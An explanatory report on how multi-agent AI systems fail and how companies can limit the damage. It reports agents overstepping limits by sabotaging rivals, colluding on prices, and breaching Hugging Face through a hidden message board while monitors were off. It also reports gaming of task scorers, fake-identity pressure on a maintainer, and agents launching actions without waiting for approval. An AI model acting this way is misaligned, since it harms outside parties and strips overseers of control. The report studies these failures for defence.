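Other failures depend more on how the agents are arranged. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) examined more than 1,600 failed runs in a study of agents that can consult a stronger model. On software repair, verification failures were again common, but agents also often ignored advice when they didn't decide for themselves when to consult. Ignored advice had hardly appeared in Cemri and colleagues' data, and it was much rarer on another benchmark, τ²-bench, than on software repair. A company that schedules expert advice for its agents should therefore check whether they use it.

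The fourteen categories also leave out many of the failures that occur in practice. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures that developers had recorded on GitHub, a site for sharing code and reporting bugs, and sorted them into 65 types. 63% of the failures belonged to types with no counterpart in Cemri and colleagues' list. Those failures came up while people were building, connecting and maintaining the systems, whereas Cemri and colleagues studied finished systems as they ran.

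Any such count depends on judgement. For *MASIF* (2026), two people audited 45 traces that a model had already labelled. Both accepted 64 of the 73 labels they reviewed, but between them they found 21 further failures, only five of which both had found. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that experts can reasonably disagree about which step caused a failure, because they have different ideas of how the agents should have done the task. The categories help a company decide what to look for, but it has to count failures in its own traces to know how often each one happens.

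### When the first answer is wrong

In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) traced how mistakes spread through teams of three agents by giving them 673 multiple-choice questions and checking which answers were wrong at each stage. The questions covered programming, logic and standardised exams. A planner proposed an answer, an executor saw it and gave its own, and a critic saw both and gave the final one. Barrak tried eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

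Barrak counted a repair by the executor when the planner's answer was wrong and the executor's was correct, and harm by the executor when the planner's answer was correct and the executor's was wrong. Barrak counted the critic's repairs and harm in the same way, by comparing the critic's answer with the executor's.

| First answers that were wrong | Programming | Exams | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
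| Gemini 2.5 Pro as planner | 0.8% | 7.4% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 as planner | 3.9% | 13.4% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o as planner | 11.0% | 40.5% | 28.6% |

Barrak concludes that the planner's error rate was the strongest predictor of whether the team failed. The executors and critics repaired the previous answer in 1.3% to 10.0% of cases, depending on the model and role, and spoiled a correct one in 0.25% to 1.9%.

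The conclusion is plausible, but the method is biased towards it. Barrak blamed the planner whenever all three agents were wrong, even if the question was so hard that each of them would have missed it alone. Barrak also reports no statistical test comparing the planner's influence with that of the other two agents. The "plan" was only a first answer to a multiple-choice question, and a real plan, such as a list of subtasks, could do more damage by sending several agents in the wrong direction.

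GPT-4o's first answers were wrong on 28.6% of the logic questions and 11.0% of the programming questions. In the team where GPT-4o also served as executor and critic, two rounds of review left both error rates unchanged. When Claude took over as executor and Gemini as critic, the error rate on the logic questions fell to 19.4%.

Gemini on its own got only 15.6% of those questions wrong. It got about 11 more of the 283 questions wrong when it was the last reviewer in a team that began with GPT-4o's answer. That is too few to be certain, but it suggests that seeing a weaker agent's answer first can mislead a strong reviewer. A company could test this cheaply by having the reviewer work out its own answer before it sees the team's.

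Barrak also calls Gemini a weak corrector because it repaired only 1.3% of cases as an executor. Barrak's repair rates appear to count all cases, including those with nothing to repair. In two of the three teams where Gemini was the executor, it was checking its own first answers, which were usually right. A repair rate is useful only as a share of the errors the reviewer received.

Agents can pass on unsupported confidence as well as wrong answers. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a team of forecasting agents working in sequence. The later agents settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence.

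### How errors add up over many steps

Even a very reliable agent will usually fail at a long task if every step has to be right. If each step succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, the chance that all n steps succeed is

P = pⁿ

With 50 steps at 98% reliability, P = 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Now add a check after each step that catches a share c of the errors, and assume the agent then corrects whatever the check catches. If e is the chance of an error at each step, the chance of success becomes

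P = (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

If 2% of steps introduce an error (e) and the check catches 80% of errors (c), 0.4% of steps leave an error behind, and the chance of success rises to about 82%. For a 95% chance of success, the check would have to catch about 95% of errors.

Checking after each step works better than checking only at the end, because an agent has to redo only the step that failed. Suppose the company checks once, at the end, and still catches 80% of bad results. When it catches one, the agents have to redo the whole job, again with a 36% chance of success. One such rerun raises the overall chance of success to only about 55%.

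Checks can also introduce errors. If the reviewer makes 1% of the correct steps wrong, the chance of success over 50 steps falls from 82% to about 50%. The harm rates in Barrak's study were on either side of 1%, so this could easily happen. A company that adds a reviewing agent needs to measure how often the agent changes right answers to wrong ones, as well as how many errors it finds.

| Fifty steps, each 98% reliable | Chance that the whole task succeeds |
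|---|---|
| No check | 36% |
| One check at the end, with one rerun | 55% |
| A check after every step | 82% |
| A check after every step that also spoils 1% of correct steps | 50% |

Real chains differ from this model in both directions. Some errors are harmless, or a later agent happens to fix them. On the other hand, Albayaydh and colleagues found across the studies they reviewed that performance gets worse faster as tasks grow longer, partly because agents repeat failed actions and reread files they have already processed. A 98% success rate measured on short tasks may therefore not hold at step 50. Skill at separate steps also doesn't guarantee skill at combining them. In one travel-planning benchmark they cite, GPT-4 met most single requirements far more often than it produced a plan that met all of them, which it did 0.6% of the time. (The chain calculation is also separate from Kim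 and colleagues' amplification figures of 17.2 and 4.4, which reflect extra computing work.)

### Why three votes may count as one

Another way to catch mistakes is to have several agents answer the same question and take the majority's answer. If three agents each err 10% of the time, and independently, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If three agents each err on 10% of questions, and their errors are independent, a majority vote cuts the error rate to 2.8% (assuming that two wrong agents give the same wrong answer). But if all three always err on the same questions, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time, and the company has paid for two extra votes that don't reduce errors.

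Most teams will fall somewhere between the two. Suppose the agents always give the same answer on a share s of the questions and answer independently on the rest. The majority is then wrong in s × 10% + (1 − s) × 2.8% of cases, or 6.4% if s is one half. Adding two more voters lowers the error rate only to about 5.4%, and no number of voters can lower it below 5%, because the shared errors remain.

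Correlated failure is when many agents make the same mistake at once because they share a model, instructions or surroundings. Barrak's all-GPT-4o teams may be an example, since the second and third agents made no net difference to the first one's error rate on two of the three sets of questions. Anthropic has seen stronger cases in its own experiments. In an early version of its game-building test, 30 agents running on the same model started at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

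A shared branch name is a small nuisance, but it shows how similar agents' choices can be even when the possible names are practically unlimited. In a writing workshop, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had given them a subject. When Anthropic asked another group of agents to each make something impressive, more than half chose either a ray tracer (a program that simulates light to draw images) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents working on similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could warn each other.

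Agents that behave alike do the most harm when they all respond to a shortage in the same way. In one experiment, Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a shared system with limited capacity. An agent could improve its job's chances by sending requests more often, as long as the others didn't do the same. With no other way to coordinate, the agents all wrote background programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. No agent's decision was absurd on its own, so testing one agent on an empty system might not have revealed the problem.

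Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and often different models. It suggests a shared forum where agents can agree on rules, but says the outcome depends on their instructions and on how inclined the model is to cooperate. For a queue, a company can use ordinary software to limit how often each agent may make requests, so it doesn't need to rely on the agents' agreement.

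Using different models may make agents less likely to make the same errors, but it's unclear how much this helps. In Barrak's study, the mixed team did better than GPT-4o checking itself. But Claude and Gemini were also better at those questions, so the study can't show whether the gain came from using different models or better ones. Kim and colleagues found little or no gain in accuracy from mixed teams. A company can count how often two models are wrong on the same questions to see how much the second one adds. It can also give the agents different information, for instance by having one check an invoice against the contract and another against the delivery record. Then even two copies of the same model are less likely to be misled by the same document.

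### Which agents should an agent believe?

An agent has to accept some information from other agents to gain much from working with them, but if it accepts everything, it will pass on their mistakes. Anthropic tested both sides of this problem in two experiments, one with an unreliable source and one in which only one agent had a valuable piece of information.

In the first experiment, a listening agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it couldn't observe. Its only information came from four scripted programs, called scouts, which reported on overlapping parts of the world. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision, and nobody told the listener that any source might be unreliable. The listener could still find the liar, because a false report would eventually contradict an honest one.

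Anthropic compared the listener with two simple strategies. One averaged all the reports, and the other dropped a scout as soon as two others had contradicted it. As the dishonest scout lied more often, the accuracy of the Sonnet models on the route task fell to 62%, while Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Newer models generally did better. The experiment used deliberate lies, but an honest agent that reads an outdated price list would also repeatedly give its colleagues false reports.

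The second experiment used what psychologists call a hidden profile. Four agents had to vote for one of two options, such as two job candidates or two properties, and could discuss them first. All four knew the facts that favoured the worse option, but the facts that favoured the better one were divided among them, so each agent knew something the others didn't. In a hiring decision, for example, all four might know that candidate A has the more impressive CV, while one knows that A invented a qualification and another knows that B has already done the same job well.

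Anthropic ran 400 such episodes for each model. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time, so the agents were capable of making the decision. Anthropic compares the result with research on human groups, where people either don't mention what only they know or don't press the point once the others seem to agree. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* reports a similar case among forecasting agents, in which criticism from the others suppressed a correct minority view.

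A developer who sees agents believe the lying scout might tell them to be more sceptical of any report that contradicts the others. That would help against the scout, but in the hiring decision the agents would then dismiss the colleague who knows about the invented qualification. Telling them to take lone reports more seriously would help with the hiring decision but give the scout more influence. Anthropic therefore argues that no general setting for trust can fix both problems.

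When three agents agree and one disagrees, the listener may be unable to tell from the split alone which side is right. Let q be the share of such disagreements in which the lone agent is right. Always siding with the majority gives the right answer in 1 − q of them, and always siding with the lone agent does so in q. If q is 30%, these strategies are right 70% and 30% of the time, and any fixed mixture of them falls in between. To do better, the listener needs information about the particular report, such as where it came from or how often that agent has been right before. A listener that can check the source and judge it correctly nine times out of ten will be right 90% of the time, whatever q is.

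Mythos 5 was the best model in both experiments, which fits this explanation. It seems to have been better at telling good reports from bad ones, a skill that can improve results on both tasks at once. However, agents rarely go back to the source unprompted. In more than 2,500 runs with 2026 models, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, found no agent that went back to the source unprompted to test another agent's factual claim, although the agents in that study represented different parties and often couldn't open each other's files. Agents inside one company can have access to the same records, so a developer can require each report to name its source and have the receiving agent open the sources whenever two reports conflict.

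People deal with the same problem through institutions. Anthropic gives the example of courts, which discount the testimony of people with something to gain but protect a lone witness. Agents have few equivalents so far, and they often keep no record of which other agents were right last time. For decisions like the hiring example, a simpler remedy is to have a program collect the facts from all four agents, including those that only one holds, and give them to a single agent to decide. That agent had nearly perfect results in Anthropic's test, so a discussion is worthwhile only when there are too many facts for one agent to read.

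## What happens when agents clash, or cooperate in ways nobody approved?

Agents with conflicting instructions may sabotage each other's work, and agents that should compete or work separately may cooperate at someone else's expense. Either can happen even if each agent behaves acceptably on its own. The most detailed evidence comes from experiments and from two incidents in 2026, in which agents being tested acted against outside organisations. Agents running the newest models usually settle their conflicts, but sometimes only after one has locked the others out.

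### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of failure based on the agents' goals and whether people want the agents to cooperate.

*Miscoordination* occurs when agents have identical goals but take incompatible actions. In one experiment, two models had to clear a path for an emergency vehicle. General-purpose models failed in 2 of 40 simulations. When one model had learned to pull over to the right, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India, the pair failed in 31 of 40.

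*Conflict* occurs when agents' goals partly differ and they end up with a result that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any other. For example, a purchasing agent told to reduce stock and a sales agent told to prevent shortages might keep cancelling and reissuing the same order until the supplier charges a fee, even though a smaller order would have suited both.

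*Collusion* is unwanted cooperation, usually in secret and at the expense of others. Agents for rival shops might keep prices high together, or agents inside one company might help each other get past a check.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as models improve, because agents with the same goal benefit from communicating well. Conflict and collusion may get worse, since a more capable agent is also better at pursuing a goal that harms others.

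### Three agents with incompatible instructions

In an experiment inspired by behaviour it had seen in real use, Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different language. The program ran on a machine they could all change. All three agents used the same model, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic watched each episode for four hours and ran 120 episodes for each model.

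Agents running on every model soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down each other's programs, disabled each other's accounts and disguised their own software to protect it. Anthropic counted an episode as settled by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all agreed on how to end the conflict.

With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Agents that reached a truce often apologised in writing, removed their malicious code and asked for a person to intervene.

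The 98% figure reflects only how the episodes ended. In some of them, a Mythos 5 agent had locked the others out before restoring their access and agreeing to a truce. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours, which is a long time if customers are using the system. Anthropic concludes that more capable models don't necessarily coordinate better and can take forceful action faster.

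Agents can also agree on something nobody authorised them to decide. In several Mythos 5 episodes, agents held a contest to see which programming language performed best. In one contest, the Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two agents abandoned the tasks their users had given them.

Nobody had told these agents to compete, so ordinary instructions from two departments could start a similar conflict. Suppose marketing tells its agent to keep every product page online during a campaign, while the legal department tells its agent to remove pages with outdated safety claims. Each agent will find that the other has reversed its work and may treat this as a fault to fix. Both instructions are reasonable, and testing either agent alone would not reveal the conflict. The company needs one person with authority over the product pages, and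 both agents need an instruction to stop and ask that person if another agent reverses their work.

### Agents that set prices

Anthropic had three to eight agents compete on price in a game where they sold the same product. They paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

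Sellers might keep prices high without talking to each other. Suppose three sellers pay $10 per item, charge $15 and share 300 customers equally, so each earns $500 a round. If one cuts its price to $14.99, it gets all the customers and earns $1,497, which is $997 more than before. But if the others respond by cutting their prices to $10, its profit falls from $500 to nothing in every later round. After two such rounds, it has lost more than it gained. Sellers that can see each other's prices and expect this response may decide not to undercut each other.

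Hammond and colleagues call this tacit collusion, as opposed to explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate. Identical prices alone don't prove collusion, because fierce competition can also push every seller to the same low price. Anthropic calls the price matching collusion but doesn't say how far the prices were above cost. A company should therefore check the gap between price and cost.

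German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017. According to a study that Hammond and colleagues cite, adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets with any competition. These algorithms were much simpler than today's agents, so margins can rise this way without language models.

A company whose agents set prices could therefore collude with its rivals without any employee intending it. Blocking messages between the agents is sensible but not enough. Before using its pricing agent, the company can also run it against copies of itself to see whether prices settle well above cost. It can also keep a record of the agent's reasoning so that a lawyer can later see why it raised a price. Hammond and colleagues warn that existing law may not cover every form of collusion between AI systems, partly because it is hard to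 say whether a simple algorithm intended anything.

A company also can't count on its agents to turn down an unfair advantage. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents in two games either a secret channel to another player or secret hints on how to win together. They told the agents that these tools were unfair to the other players and could be refused. Ten of twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time.

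The two that refused, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, often accepted when the offer no longer mentioned unfairness. Claude then accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time. These acceptances are weaker evidence of a willingness to cheat, since an agent that doesn't know a tool is unfair has less reason to refuse it. When Zeng and Rudzicz stopped telling agents to maximise their score, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints also fell, from 100% to 14%, but it still always accepted the channel. A company that has told its pricing agent only to maximise profit could start by changing that instruction.

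### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. Each agent had its own task and was supposed to work in isolation, but the agents found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal service they all used.

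OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was gathering pace, over 90% quickly joined in. The investigators warn that they relied heavily on AI agents to read the records and may have missed some errors.

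Most of the agents on the board had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had already found the expected answers by cheating, but believed an automated scorer would also check their method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. But OpenAI's scorer didn't check the method, so the intrusion couldn't have improved their results.

The agents organised themselves much like a company. One assigned hundreds of jobs to others. Some of its recruits persuaded agents that had nearly used up their budgets to run experiments, even though these could ruin those agents' own tasks. Wijk and colleagues report that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected the research to be useful and were inclined to help their peers. OpenAI describes one agent that stopped because it had no permission to attack a real company.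 Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first continued as if someone with authority had approved it. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

People at OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. In late May, one team saw agents using a message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security alert on 27 June led staff to such a board, but they decided not to stop the evaluation. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and the security team rebuilt the service, which erased the board. The leaders of that response didn't know what the agents had been using it for. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had made a new board.

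OpenAI also ran these evaluations without the monitors it used elsewhere to read agents' reasoning. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson writes that OpenAI disabled monitoring intentionally, while OpenAI says only that the monitors "did not run". OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

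The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face, which disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. It then isolated the model behind most of the activity and paused part of its training programme. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it gives tools to models at least this capable during training or evaluation, and is training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

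### Agents in separate tests at a government institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, found a similar incident on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

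In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. In another case, an agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Agents in later runs found and used them. Anderson identifies the agents that coordinated this way as copies of Mythos 5.

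AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It had also misconfigured some tasks so that they seemed impossible to complete within the rules. The misconfiguration doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents acted the same way when they had everything they needed. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of its first alert and found no resulting harm. It then helped GitHub remove what the agents had left there. It is adding live monitoring, tighter limits on internet access and checks that each task can be solved as intended.

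In both incidents, agents found each other through a place where they could all write. A shared file store, ticketing system or public website can therefore link agents that a company runs separately, just as a shared calendar can.

OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training its models to work in teams. If so, developers face a difficult choice, because the same training makes agents useful to companies. Training agents to resist others can also go wrong. Anderson cites a test in which agents ran competing businesses. Claude lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels after Anthropic trained it for business and to withstand hostile agents. These behaviours disappeared when Anthropic left out that training.

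### Does a group of safe agents stay safe?

Anderson argues that safety often fails to carry over from individual agents to groups. A few clear counterexamples are enough to show that a company can't infer a group's safety from tests of its members. The stronger claim, that working in a group usually makes agents behave worse, would need evidence from many models and kinds of work.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with organisations of agents that had different roles. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic. In ten of the twelve tasks, a consultancy had to write a business plan for a situation based on cases where American regulators had accused companies of breaking the law. In the other two, software teams built a news recommender and a system for deciding which intensive-care patients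 to treat for sepsis. In the news data, misinformation was more popular than accurate articles, and the hospital system could save money by missing cases of sepsis.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher on a seven-point ethics scale based on Anthropic's published principles for Claude. Part of that gap came from single agents refusing the work, which earned a perfect ethics score, but it was still 2.27 points when Shen and colleagues left out all refusals. A model had graded the plans, so they also asked people to rate 74 of them without knowing who had produced each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave the organisations an average of 0.38 and the single agents 0.72.

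The transcripts suggest how this happened. A manager agent split up the work, and agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, didn't consider the ethics of the whole plan. Some agents objected, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one software run, an agent proposed a strategy that spread as much misinformation as possible and asked a colleague for approval. The colleague had built a more balanced system, yet approved the proposal without mentioning the difference.

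Shen and colleagues then repeated the comparison with Opus 4.5. They wanted to know whether the newer model improved single agents and organisations equally or reduced the difference between them. Leaving out the constant terms, their equation is

score = β₁ × organisation + β₂ × newer model + β₃ × organisation × newer model

where "organisation" and "newer model" are each 1 if true and 0 if not. The ethics gap between an organisation and a single agent is β₁ with Opus 4.1 and β₁ + β₃ with Opus 4.5. All scores run from 0 to 1.

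| Task | Ethics gap, Opus 4.1 | Ethics gap, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 |

With Opus 4.5, the gap between the single agent and the organisation nearly closed on two kinds of task but didn't change on the third, news recommendation. Even there, the newer model raised both the single agent's and the organisation's scores by 0.213, so an organisation using Opus 4.5 did better than a single agent using Opus 4.1. Claude Sonnet 4 had a similarly large gap, but the two GPT models did not, and GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores in both arrangements. These results support the modest claim well, but support the stronger one only for some models. They also don't show that a better model will close the gap on a company's own tasks, so the company has to test the group of agents it plans to use.

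### When willing agents stop waiting for approval

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, ask whether corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct or stop it, carries over to groups. In their model, an agent can act immediately, wait for a person to decide, or switch itself off. The action has a value u, which the agent doesn't know, and switching off is worth 0. The person knows u but sometimes makes mistakes, and approves the action with probability

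p(u) = e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1)

A larger β means a more error-prone person. The agent is corrigible if it expects waiting to be worth at least as much as either acting or switching off. If its belief about u follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this is true when

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

In other words, the agent waits if it is uncertain enough about the action to value a fallible person's judgement.

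Suppose two agents each control an advertising campaign and share one marketing manager. Each expects that, running alone, its own campaign would earn $0.48 million and the other's would lose $0.48 million. With σ and β both equal to 1, the limit is 0.5 (in millions of dollars), so either agent would wait for the manager if the other campaign were off.

If both campaigns run, they split the budget and together earn 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Once the second agent launches its campaign, the first has to consider only what its own would add:

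(0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂) − u₂ = 0.4(u₁ − u₂)

The first agent expects this to be 0.384, with a variance of 0.32, which lowers the limit to 0.16. It is now too confident to wait. If it waited, the manager might run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money. The second agent reasons the same way, and the only stable outcome is that both launch without asking.

Agrawal and colleagues also prove that corrigibility does carry over, for any number of agents, when the values of their actions simply add up. Two campaigns with separate budgets and different customers might come close to meeting this condition. A shared budget makes the value of one agent's action depend on what the other does, and shared stock or customers could have the same effect.

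This is a mathematical result about two agents that decide at the same moment and can't communicate, and Agrawal and colleagues didn't test it on language models. It also assumes the agents can override the manager. If the advertising software won't launch a campaign without the manager's approval, an agent that would prefer not to wait has to wait anyway.

### Evidence from outside tests

The two 2026 incidents affected real organisations, but both began in tests with weaker safeguards than commercial products have. OpenAI later found that using ChatGPT's usual software and instructions in such tests can reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. AISI found no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

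It is also unclear whether the group made well-behaved agents misbehave. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but only about 1,200 used the board, and Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find it unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The group certainly made these agents more capable, because they shared discoveries that Wijk and colleagues think even a single long-running agent would probably not have made.

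The most relevant case from real operation is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a hacking group used Claude by splitting the work into parts that looked harmless and giving them to separate agents. Anderson considers this a clear example of monitoring that failed because no single part revealed the attack. Because people planned it, the case is weak evidence of how often agents go wrong unprompted, but the same gap could exist in an ordinary finance department. One agent might add a new supplier, another match its invoice to an order and a third release the payment. If a fraudster sent the original request, all three could stay within their limits and still pay the fraudster.

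## How should work and permissions be divided among agents?

A company should give each agent one job, only the access that job needs, and a limit on the damage it can do before a person or a program has to decide whether it may continue. These limits work best when they are built into the systems where actions take effect, such as the payment system or the database, because an agent can misread or ignore a written instruction but can't spend more than the payment system allows. Since every control delays or blocks some legitimate work, the company should use the fewest controls that keep the worst plausible loss acceptable.

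### Start from the worst loss

The three finance agents described earlier could each stay within their limits and together pay a fraudster. Adding a reviewing agent at each step might not prevent this, because all three reviewers might accept the same forged document. The company could instead set its payment system to refuse the first payment to any new bank account until an employee has phoned the supplier on a known number. This control applies to every such payment, whichever agent the fraudster deceived.

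OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) offers a measure for choosing such controls: the "maximum completed effect", or the most serious outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. An agent that sends replies to customers can send a message the company can't take back. If the agent can only draft replies, the worst outcome is a bad draft, plus any harm from the private records it read while writing.

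For losses of money, a manager can make a rough estimate:

worst loss = largest loss per action × actions before something stops the agent × share the company can't recover

Suppose an agent can issue refunds of up to $200 and could issue 500 overnight before staff arrive. If the company would recover half of any wrong payments, the most it could lose is $50,000. Capping each refund at $50 would reduce that to $12,500, while limiting the agent to 40 refunds a night would reduce it to $4,000. If the company can accept a $4,000 loss and rarely has more than 30 genuine refunds a night, the nightly limit is enough. This estimate doesn't work for a leak of medical records, which nobody can reverse, so the company has to restrict what the agent can read.

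*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) compared blocking harmful actions with punishing them. Agents running on a Grok model lived in a simulated town where they could steal or set fire to buildings. When software blocked crimes before they took effect, the agents attempted 341 across 18 runs and none succeeded, which follows from the design. When the software allowed crimes and punished them afterwards, punished agents typically committed another within one simulated hour. One agent, whose prompt encouraged crime, was responsible for most of the offences, and the researchers had designed the blocking system they tested. Still, the result gives a company little reason to expect that penalties will restrain an agent as they might restrain an employee.

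### Dividing the work

The first choice is whether a step needs an agent. Reid and colleagues recommend a fixed workflow wherever one is sufficient. In invoice processing, a program can compare the amount with the purchase order and pass only mismatches to an agent. OpenAI's guide gives an example of an agent that handles the whole job. When a document-signing subscription is about to lapse, the agent tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor and amount are within the agent's limits, but a renewal commits the company to a contract. A fixed program would have stopped because its rules didn't cover renewals.

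Where agents are worth having, each should have one role with a clear end. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes a human resources agent that explains parental leave, calculates eligibility, suggests a plan and files the request. If the employee gets the wrong leave, it may be unclear whether human resources, IT or the compliance team should fix the agent. One role can include several steps, which avoids the overhead of extra handoffs. A good place to divide the work is where the required access changes. The first three steps only read information, so one agent could do them and another could file the request.

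Each shared file, calendar or database also needs one owner, the only agent or program that can change it. Other agents send their changes to the owner as requests. Reid and colleagues describe a case without an owner in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work together. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 model invented a mailing list of 93 people and asked a Claude agent to look it up. Claude created an empty file named as if it were an export of the list, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. An owner of the contact data could have refused any list without a source. Reid and colleagues also suggest labelling each shared file with its creator and the evidence it is based on.

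### Structured handoffs and the final check

In Reid and colleagues' example of the contractor flying to a conference in Sydney, the chatbot passed on the request accurately, but the booking agent still bought the wrong ticket because nothing in the plain-text request contradicted its assumptions about the traveller.

With a structured handoff, the chatbot has to fill in a form, and software checks the form before anyone buys a ticket.

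| Field | What the contractor wrote | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Sydney | The entry passes |
| Departure date | "Next week" | The chatbot looks up the conference dates |
| Departure airport | Nothing | Booking stops until the contractor answers |
| Cabin class | Nothing | Booking stops until the contractor answers |

The check is easy to run but finds only missing or invalid entries. If the chatbot had entered a guessed airport, the form would have passed. Because models often invent plausible values, the form should also record where each value came from, and the booking software should reject any airport with no source. A form can also leave out information its designers didn't expect, such as a traveller's need for a wheelchair, so the original message should accompany it.

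Software can apply other rules between stages, for example rejecting a fare above the company's limit. But the trip could still fail even if every agent does its part correctly, for example because the flight lands after the conference has started. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend checking the final output against the user's original task. For a trip, this means comparing the itinerary with the contractor's message while the reservation can still be cancelled. A check against only the form would miss any mistake the chatbot made when filling it in. An orchestrator is a natural place for this check, and central coordination also limited errors better than independent work in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

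### Giving each agent only the access it needs

Least privilege is the rule that an agent gets only the access its present task needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies it at five levels. For an agent that has to find out why a supplier's invoice is unpaid, they could look like this:

- **Tools:** it can search the ledger but has no payment tool.
- **Timing:** it can search emails only if the ledger doesn't explain the delay.
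- **Details of the request:** it can look up this supplier only.
- **Returned data:** the software hides bank account numbers in the results.
- **Delegation:** a helper that searches the emails gets no access to the ledger.

Companies often give agents much more access than they need because it is easier. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant asked to summarise the open issues in one GitHub code repository. The assistant needs two read-only tools. A common type of access token, which works like a password, gives it about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and lets it use them in every repository the user can access.

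Agents don't reliably limit themselves to the access they need. In a study that Parkinson and colleagues cite, 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of cases. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that training reduced such overreach in a small model from 4.56% to 0.79%. The paper advises using this training alongside permission checks and isolated computing environments, since some overreach remains.

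Access should also expire. OpenAI advises companies to give agents short-lived credentials for a particular task and system instead of permanent or shared passwords. An attacker who steals a credential that can read one supplier's invoices for 15 minutes can do little with it, but a permanent key to the whole finance system stays dangerous until someone finds and cancels it.

### Delegation and the confused deputy

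An agent that starts a sub-agent should not be able to give it more access than it has itself. Usually it should give it less:

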